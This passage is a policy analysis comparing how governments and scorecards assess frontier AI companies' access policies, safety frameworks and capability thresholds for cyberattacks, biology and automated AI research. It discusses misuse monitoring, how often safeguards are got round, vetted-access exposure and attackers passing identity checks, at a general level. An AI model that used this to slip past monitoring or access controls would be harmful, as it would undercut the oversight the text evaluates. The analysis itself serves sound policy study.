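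A city choosing software for its water system learns much less. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or even say whether it had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted Astra and found the process productive. From this the city could learn that a review happened, but not whether the NSA found Astra more dangerous than another model or which safeguards it wanted.

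Even a published label wouldn't show large differences between models. If the NSA's test had 100 points and a threshold of 60, models scoring 61 and 95 would both be covered, while a model scoring 59 would not, even though it would be almost as capable as the one scoring 61. A missing label would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model was weak, that its weights were open, or that the developer hadn't volunteered it.

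The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, raised a similar concern in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning that the system will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Secrecy makes developers more likely to stay out. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

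### How much has to be secret?

The government has good reasons to classify the test itself. If its tasks became public, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers important. Semafor's *View* added that early knowledge of new hacking abilities has strategic value for attack and defence, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private. A public list of partners would also show thieves where to look for access to powerful models, though Anthropic evidently thought this risk tolerable when it named eleven partners in April.

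De Mooy accepts that the government should review these models and classify some technical details, but she objects to keeping the whole process secret. She proposes judging the process by five questions. The table shows what outsiders knew by late 2026 and what she would publish.

| Question | Publicly known | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, without clear definitions | The categories of ability that lead to the label, the standard of evidence and the decision process |
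| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | A maximum period, with release by default when it ends |
| Who gets access? | Companies and government select partners together | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish results | Yearly statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction |

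She suggests adding a public screening threshold to the classified test. Export controls have long worked this way. Published limits, such as those on encryption key length, let companies work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, the threshold might be an amount of training computation or a specified cyber capability. A developer whose model met it would know to expect a review, and the NSA would then run its classified test.

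De Mooy acknowledges that computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A company can stay just under a limit, and a small amount of further training can add dangerous abilities. She would therefore combine the computation screen with tests of the model's abilities and checks for later changes to it.

A screen would tell developers when to expect a review, but buyers need to know the result. For them, De Mooy's more useful idea is a fixed list of outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay for a set time, or restriction under a named law. If the NSA cleared one company's model to proceed and another's for limited deployment, an agency could compare those decisions without seeing the test questions.

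The case for secrecy is weak for most items in the table. An appeals procedure or a time limit reveals nothing about a cyberattack. OpenAI already publicly describes its own cyber thresholds, so it would be a modest step for the government to describe its thresholds in similar detail. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, but that is a reason to update the rules often, which the government could do in public. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson said more frankly that the government would not necessarily share information widely even if it was unclassified.

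### The civilian testing centre

The government already had a body that could have supplied public comparisons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. But the center did publish some assessments of what models could do and how they compared.

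In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing them while they put the executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to remove a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The center kept testing models internally. OpenAI, whose models it tests, was among the companies that argued for preserving the center's role.

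The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A city or a foreign ministry can't rerun a classified test, so it has to trust whoever announces the result. Trusting the result will be harder if the testers report to the White House, which also decides who gets the models.

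### When the agency is the customer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a different part of access, namely what an approved customer may do with a model. The two disagreed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. In June 2026, after a G7 summit, Trump said the company was no longer a national security threat, but the case was still in the federal courts late that month.

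The outcome matters to other agencies because a supplier's conditions can conflict with the government's idea of lawful use. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the AI systems these agencies adopt must be reliable and controllable, and must comply with the law and government policy. The summarised conditions don't mention a supplier's usage policy, so an official could follow the memorandum and still break the contract with the supplier.

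A buyer cannot learn a model's permitted uses from the covered label. Suppose a police agency is choosing between two covered models. One company forbids using its model to monitor citizens, while the other allows any lawful use. The models may be equally good at hacking, but only the second is available for lawful monitoring. The agency would need to compare the permitted uses and find out whether the supplier can change them during the contract and what happens if the two sides disagree.

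In June, the US government, which had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", approved Mythos 5 for organisations defending important infrastructure. The designation was evidently not a technical judgement that nobody should use the company's models, though a foreign buyer could easily misread it as one.

### The September accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

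The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no detailed technical standards for auditors to apply, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. None of the accord's four layers deals with which customers may use a model.

On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" in place and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

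These milestones will make the companies' arrangements look more alike without necessarily making them comparable. The auditors must assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If one company intends to block all requests for working exploits and another intends only to record them, both could pass. An official comparing the two audit results would see no difference, even though only the first company would block an attacker's requests.

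The accord might still lead to common definitions, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A separate executive order signed the same day called for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. That definition would cover the technology as a whole, so an agency comparing access policies would still need definitions of a dangerous ability, a vetted user and an adequate safeguard.

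### The view from allied countries

The June restrictions showed America's allies that a decision in Washington could cut users abroad off from a model overnight. Hurel, giving her own views in a RUSI commentary, thinks such decisions will encourage other countries to build their own models or depend more on open ones, including Chinese ones. The August framework did little to reassure allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

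Hurel accepts that governments may need early access to powerful models. But she objects that "trusted partner" and "preview access" describe political status, when an agency needs a technical description. If a British ministry were told it was a trusted partner, it would still have to ask whether it could test the model without safeguards, how many staff could use it, and when access would end.

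Hurel contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. Publishing these powers helps anyone who wants to challenge a decision, but the Act does not settle what access an evaluator should get. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" for independent evaluators without defining it, and she notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

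She also asks whether the order's 30 days is the least time officials need for a cyber review or just what the two sides could agree on, and whether the government's access covers only the ability being tested. Formal standards may take years, so she would start by publishing what triggers a review and what an organisation must do to become a trusted partner. Other governments could then use the same criteria, even if they kept their own tests secret.

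## Have shared questionnaires and scorecards made policies comparable?

Governments can get companies' answers into one format without a law or a classified test. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has asked AI companies to answer a shared questionnaire since 2025, and several nonprofits have checked companies' safety frameworks against common lists. These projects make it much easier to see which subjects a company covers and how firm its commitments are. They are far less useful for judging whether two companies' safeguards are equally strong, and they barely address which customers may use which models.

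### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a form on which organisations can report how they follow the code. It has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects ranging from risk assessment to the labelling of AI-generated content. None of the sections is mainly about who may use a model.

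Most of the answers are free text. For example, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks and provides a blank text box for the answer. Other questions, such as whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, need only a yes or no.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the first cycle by researchers from two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It covers the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Developers of large models answered the same questions as telephone companies and consultancies.

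The researchers also interviewed people who had designed or used the form, and collected 110 survey responses. About half the respondents had heard of the form but did not know it in detail. That figure is weak evidence about the wider industry, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. The reports are better evidence, because the researchers had all of them.

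The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about its models. An official comparing how two companies test models before release might therefore find that one describes the tests it ran on a single model while the other describes its general procedure.

Many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Companies tended to reply that they had policies on privacy, but gave little detail about, for example, how they obscured personal information in training data. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Companies described attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Two companies could both truthfully write that they test their safeguards, even if one company's safeguards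 stop 99% of harmful requests and the other's stop 60%.

About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages. Some of the large developers, which had the most to report, linked to their system cards and safety frameworks instead of answering. Officials then have to read the documents that the questionnaire was supposed to make easier to compare, and the company may have changed them since it filed the report.

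Organisations in a 2024 pilot had already asked the OECD for clearer instructions, explanations of key terms and fewer repetitive questions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

But the format was loose for a good reason. A three-person consultancy can't answer questions about training data that only a model developer has seen, so a rigid form would have excluded it. Some companies also didn't want to be compared. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the participants heard objections to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Bogen and colleagues point out that this reluctance hurts careful companies, whose better practices do little for their reputation if readers can't see the difference.

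### What the 2026 version changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It is more structured and has separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and organisations that use the results. According to the OECD (2026), it also covers newer technology such as AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue.

The separate questions should stop different kinds of organisations from answering as if they did the same job. They will be needed because the new version is mainly meant to attract more participants, especially small firms. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Fayston Preparatory School. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not among them.

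Bogen and colleagues had also recommended adding quantitative measures, minimum expectations for answers, and details of any independent audit. The OECD's announcement of the changes mentions none of these. Two model developers will now answer the same questions from the same point of view, but one could still report blocked requests while the other reports banned accounts.

### A checklist of twelve frameworks

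METR instead read what companies had already published. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of twelve companies' safety frameworks contains. It also quotes the companies one after another on each element, which may be its most useful feature for an official who would otherwise have to search twelve documents.

All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights. Nine include capability thresholds, and only seven discuss how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Six companies' frameworks include all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

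METR doesn't present the catalogue as a ranking and notes that some frameworks differ substantially. *Published company policies*, its index of the documents, states that listing them is not an endorsement. But a reader who sees nine ticks beside each of six companies could easily conclude that their frameworks are about equally good.

### Scores on 65 criteria

In 2024 the researchers Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric for making finer distinctions. It had seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but they didn't use it to grade any companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies as METR on 65 narrower criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI.

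The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

For each criterion, a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that partly addresses it gets 25%, and one that addresses it well gets 75%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups, and a second did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each.

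Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately used a standard drawn from industries with decades of practice, and no AI company would be expected to meet all of it yet, so the scores don't show how close a company is to being safe. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing text on every criterion, which means most companies could commit to a good deal more by adopting text that others have already written.

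G42's third place, with 24%, needs some caution because SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The study discloses this.

Most or all of the companies shared some gaps. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven had nothing on internal audits of AI risk. No company promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

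The most serious gap for anyone comparing access policies is that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate of 1% for attempts to get round them. OpenAI gave the best written description of what its safeguards should achieve, including restricting access to vetted users. But the researchers read only the safety frameworks, so the details of trusted access programmes, which are mostly in other documents, had almost no effect on the scores.

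### Google DeepMind in both comparisons

METR and SaferAI both assessed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR found all nine elements it looks for, but the SaferAI study scored the document only 20% overall and 12% for governance.

| Subject | METR | Stelling and colleagues | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, in words | Present | 25% | Only one level for most risks |
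| Security standard for the weights, in words | Present | 75% | Refers to published security levels and gives reasons for each |
| Safeguards for released models | Present | 50% | Describes measures that Google "may include" |
| Accountability | Present | 12% for governance as a whole | Little detail on who decides or who checks the decision |

The accountability row best shows how the same text can get both a tick and a low score. Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils that helped oversee it. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Google still says somebody will review the decision, so METR records accountability as present. Stelling and colleagues lowered the score because outsiders can no longer tell which body will do the review.

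METR measures presence, while SaferAI scores how fully and firmly a framework describes a process. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the process is any good. Google could regain the points it lost by naming its councils again, even if their members approved every release. A company could also describe a capability threshold in full detail but set it so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

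The scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments. xAI received 75% for its commitment to tell the public about risks, one of the highest scores on that criterion. Yet it had released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite having committed to share its test results.

### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is meant to cover what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including test results, outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers, and lobbying. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

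Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the 37 indicators covers which customers can get a restricted model. One tracks whether a company has filed a Hiroshima report, so completing the OECD's questionnaire can help a company's grade.

The index and the SaferAI study rank Google and Meta in opposite orders. Meta scored 21% in the SaferAI study, one point more than Google, because it made more explicit commitments to model risks and monitor released systems. On the index, Google got a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-. (AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other conduct, had given Google 20% and Meta 5% overall.) The SaferAI and index results aren't independent, because SaferAI gave the institute its indicators and evidence for that part of the index. But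 the institute's experts did their own grading several months later, when some of the frameworks had changed.

The experts could weight each indicator as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An official who disagrees with Google's C can read the evidence but can't recalculate the grade. Low grades are especially hard to interpret because the institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It sent every company a survey to fill some of the gaps, but four of the nine did not respond.

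### How easily the rankings change

SaferAI publishes enough detail to test how much its ranking depends on the weights. If a ministry that cares mainly about safeguards gave risk treatment half the total weight instead of a quarter, and split the rest equally among the other three groups, Google would then beat Meta by about 23% to 21%. Microsoft, three points behind Meta in the published ranking, would also move slightly ahead of it.

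Small disagreements about the text could also change the order at the top. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three of OpenAI's scores from 50% to 75% would add about 1.2 points, enough to close its gap with Anthropic. The researchers say that reasonable people could disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. The conclusion that Anthropic and OpenAI had much more detailed frameworks than Cohere is therefore safer than the conclusion that Anthropic's was better than OpenAI's.

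Scores also go out of date quickly, and a government using Anthropic's or Google's today would be judging a policy that is no longer in force. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 and had revised four more times by July. The old version earned 50% for its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short, but the February rewrite dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Google, by contrast, has partly addressed a weakness that lowered its score. It lost points for having a single threshold for most risks, and in April it added a lower one for some of them.

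The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Changes in its grades are also hard to interpret, because the July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use. A company's grade may have fallen because it behaved worse or because it did badly on the new indicators.

### The case for grading companies anyway

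Stelling and colleagues reply that public scores expose gaps that companies could close. G42 commits to annual outside audits, for example, which makes it harder for another company to argue that such a commitment is impractical. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five companies that the researchers regarded as leading in AI capability. Companies outside that group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, but a regulator can at least ask the leaders why they haven't made the same promises.

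Publicity puts some pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the companies' grades and the institute's finding that four leading companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. A company that cares about its reputation with recruits and regulators may improve its practices in response, or it may just write a more impressive framework.

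Scorecards also give companies a reason to make their promises specific, because the SaferAI study deducts points for vagueness. California's fines encourage vagueness and are probably the stronger incentive, but replacing "will" with "may" now at least lowers a company's score.

Governments may gain more from learning to score policies than from the published totals. Officials at the EU's AI Office have to decide whether a company's risk tiers and safeguards are adequate. To do so, they must find the relevant passage, judge how firm it is and give reasons that the company can challenge. They could practise by scoring public frameworks that outsiders have already assessed, which would also show them where two officials read the same sentence differently. The SaferAI criteria already overlap with parts of the EU's Code of Practice, and the researchers suggest matching the two more closely.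 An agency could then keep the criteria relevant to its decision, choose its own weights, and rescore only the passages that change when a company publishes a new version.

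## Can different thresholds be converted into one unit?

If companies won't write their danger thresholds in the same terms, a government could try converting them. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe abilities and Google's describes harm, but in principle both can be converted into estimated damage in dollars per year. Anterola and colleagues worked out such a conversion in July 2026 and proposed a common minimum threshold, though companies could still set stricter ones.

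The method is good at showing which facts about an access policy matter. Its dollar figures are currently too uncertain to use for deciding who should get access to a model, and it gives no figure for biology.

### How the conversion works

For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

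The analyst calculates this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, then subtracts. The difference is the harm the model adds when anyone can use it. The analyst multiplies that difference by an exposure factor to get the added harm under another release condition, such as access for vetted users only. Public access has an exposure factor of 1.

For phishing, Anterola and colleagues start from 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each. The harm without AI is $80 billion a year. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. That would add 1.92 million thefts and $19.2 billion of harm.

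For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a firm's computers and demand payment, the estimate starts from 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, and each success costs $4 million. The model adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed, causing another $12 billion in damage. The added damage from ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year.

These calculations count only the harm from extra attempts and assume that existing criminals don't improve. If existing phishers also improved from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion in harm.

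### What gating has to achieve

The table gives the exposure factors that Anterola and colleagues chose and the added harm that results.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
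| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Open weights score above 1 because users can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and build it into automated tools. Vetted access has a wide range because its score depends on the attacker. A petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, but a foreign intelligence service can set up a front company that will pass.

Their reference point is $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's SB 53. To stay below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access.

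That target is more useful than it may look, because the exposure factor breaks down into things an auditor could measure:

exposure = access × ability × speed × missed detection + leakage

Suppose a trusted access programme admits 10% of the criminals who would have used a public version. Those criminals get 90% of the model's ability, rate limits halve the number of attacks they can make, and monitoring misses 20% of their misuse. Multiplying these four factors gives 0.9%. If stolen accounts and other leaks add 0.6%, the total is 1.5%, which is equal to the limit.

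The same sum can compare two programmes. Suppose one company admits 1% of criminals, but its monitoring misses half of their misuse. Another admits 5%, but misses only 5% of their misuse. If everything else is equal, the second company's exposure is half the first's. Its entry requirements look less strict, though, so an official who compared only those would wrongly pick the first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme pages don't give these rates, so for now nobody outside the companies can do the sum with real numbers.

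### How firm is the $67.9 billion?

The best-supported input is the starting total of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage worldwide. It comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues, who combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures on security spending. Even this has a 90% confidence range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (The FBI received complaints about $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, but most victims never file one.)

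The authors acknowledge that almost everything else is their own guess. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm would add up to $500 billion. They also guessed how many extra attempts AI would cause, and cite no source for the exposure factors.

The 60% success rate for ransomware comes from a simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimated success rates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They leave the discrepancy as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by about $15 billion.

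Their conclusion about public access holds despite much of this uncertainty. With the lowest baseline, public access would still add $13.6 billion a year in harm. With the central baseline, their estimate of the extra harm would have to be 68 times too high to change the conclusion.

The conclusion about vetted access is much less certain. The $0.32 billion estimate is based on the assumption that vetting cuts exposure to 0.9% for the gangs behind ransomware attacks on large firms. If the true figure were 4.7%, the total would reach $1 billion. Nobody has measured this exposure, so a government should not take the table as evidence that vetting works. Anterola and colleagues call the 1.5% an audit target for the same reason.

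SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while the paper's $1 billion line applies to the total for a whole year. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes, such as the 1.92 million thefts of $10,000, and none of these comes close to being a catastrophe under the law. The result also depends on which line is used. Even public release would pass under the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

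### Leaving out the defenders

The calculation sets the defensive benefits of AI to zero, although these benefits are the whole argument for Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

Anterola and colleagues tested how AI defences would change their estimate. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks by less sophisticated criminals, where the researchers think AI defences are most mature. If defences cancelled half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they cancelled all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion, still far above the reference line.

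That answers the worry about public access, at least on their numbers, but it doesn't help with the harder choice between a narrow programme and a broad one. Because the formula counts the benefit of defence as zero, admitting another user can never reduce harm. It therefore always rates a smaller programme as better, and keeping the model inside the company as best. OpenAI argues that admitting thousands of defenders will prevent more harm than the occasional impostor causes, but the formula can't test that claim because it counts only the harm from impostors.

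Suppose that widening a programme from 50 organisations to 3,000 adds $200 million a year in harm from misuse but prevents $2 billion in harm from attacks on hospitals and water utilities. The present method would count only the $200 million. Estimating the prevented harm would be difficult, though perhaps no harder than estimating how many phishing emails AI will cause. Anterola and colleagues say a parallel model of the defensive benefits is needed.

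### A trigger that does not need the dollars

Their proposed minimum threshold is based on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on any of these figures. If a model can complete the whole attack at all, its developer would have to add stronger safeguards. Every tester would use the same software around the model and the same budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

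Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion, so if a threshold doesn't state a token budget, the developer can choose one that keeps the model below the threshold.

A single completion is a sensible threshold because no model released before 2026 had managed one, so the first marked a real change in ability. It is also harder to dispute than a threshold of, say, 5%, which somebody would have to justify. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it in April 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had the same duty at the same time.

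However, the trigger and the dollar model of harm don't fit together very well. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm under public access, through phishing and other simple crimes. That is about 50 times the reference line, yet it wouldn't set off the trigger. The paper argues that the trigger doesn't depend on the harm model, which only explains why the change in ability is important. That is reasonable, but it means the common minimum is a test of one ability, and the conversion into dollars does little to set it.

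As of December 2026, the lowest trigger also does little to distinguish the leading companies' models, because both OpenAI and Anthropic passed it in April and have since released models that are better at hacking. Anterola and colleagues foresaw this and propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws unaided and for breaking into well-defended targets. They suggest testing for the first of these with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. The best score they found on the full set was about 20%.

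### How reliable is "at least one success"?

Anterola and colleagues add a statistical safeguard so that the trigger doesn't depend on one lucky run. The tester fixes the number of runs in advance, then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for the true success rate, estimated from the results. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the 95% interval is about 3% to 56%. The trigger applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero.

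This safeguard has no effect. A single success rules out a success rate of exactly zero, so the lower end of the interval is then always above zero. It is about 0.25% after 1 success in 10 runs and about 0.05% after 1 in 50, and both satisfy the rule. The rule therefore requires only one success, so a single lucky run is enough to meet it.

The result then depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model's true success rate is 5%, the chance of at least one success is about 40% in 10 runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 92% in 50 runs. If two companies each ran ten tests on identical models with this success rate, there would be about a 48% chance that only one of them would have to add safeguards.

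Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents a company from stopping as soon as its results look favorable, but the company could still choose a small number. A common rule would therefore need to set the number of runs for everyone, just as it sets the budget.

One fix is to require a lower bound above some useful figure, such as 5%. A model would then need three successes in ten runs to meet the threshold. The result would no longer depend on a single run, but GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, would fall below the threshold.

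If the aim is caution, a better fix is to use the upper end of the interval. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. A regulator could require stronger safeguards unless the company showed that the rate was below 5%, which by the same method would take 72 runs without a success. A test with few runs would then count against the developer instead of in its favour. The drawbacks are that 72 runs would use 7.2 billion tokens, and that a model with a true rate of 1%, well below the limit, would still fail the test about half the time.

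Even a well-run test has to be repeatable. Britain's AI Security Institute first reported 3 completions out of 10 for Mythos Preview, then 6 out of 10 in a later evaluation. The trigger applies in both cases, but only the later result would have crossed a 50% threshold.

### Why biology has no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but nobody can fill it in. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three inputs are hypothetical, and there is no record of outcomes to correct them. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen all the time, so a bad estimate of how many succeed will eventually conflict with police reports or insurance claims.

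Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of getting through all the practical stages after that, including the laboratory work, which makes its overall chance 0.5%. A perfect AI planner would raise that only to 1%, because the group's chance of getting through the practical stages would still be 1%.

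They don't find this very comforting. Some stages have several routes, so an attacker who fails at one can try another. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. Design software and laboratory robots may also be weakening the practical obstacles.

No existing test covers the whole chain as the simulated network attack does. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts, but answering such questions is only part of one stage. Anthropic's own trials, which measured how much a model's help improved people's written plans, come closer. The improvement was a factor of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus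 4.5. The trials were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and outsiders can't repeat them, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may mean nothing.

Anterola and colleagues instead propose a specification for a future threshold. Panels of experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and the threshold would apply if a simulation based on those estimates showed, for example, a doubling of the overall chance of success. The help would have to come at the practical stages, because models already do so well at the informational ones that counting those would trigger the threshold every time. The plan is sensible, but the panel it needs doesn't exist yet. An agency that saw a single "harm score" for biology today would have good reason to ask where the inputs came from.

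### Measuring speed instead of harm

AI that automates AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, though it doesn't harm anyone directly. No one has data on how that would happen, so for this category Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of expected harm. Their threshold is AI progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months.

The number is a compromise between OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's is two years of progress in one year, which amounts to one extra year. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate of progress for "several months". If that means three months, a company makes 15 months of progress in three, which is also one extra year. Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's version because reaching it takes a more advanced model, so everybody should be able to accept it as a minimum.

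The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores from many tests into one number. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. That gain of 16 points in 134 days is equivalent to 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress had sped up by a factor of about 2.7, well short of five.

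However, the answer depends heavily on which period is treated as normal. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The baseline starts with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that change. If Anthropic's earlier trend was slower by the same proportion, it was about 8.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview's rate was 5.1 times that, just over the threshold. This is only a rough check, since Anthropic's index uses different tests from Epoch's. But Anterola and colleagues accept either 2024 or the whole period from 2018 to 2024 as a baseline, and the choice of baseline could determine whether Mythos Preview crosses the threshold.

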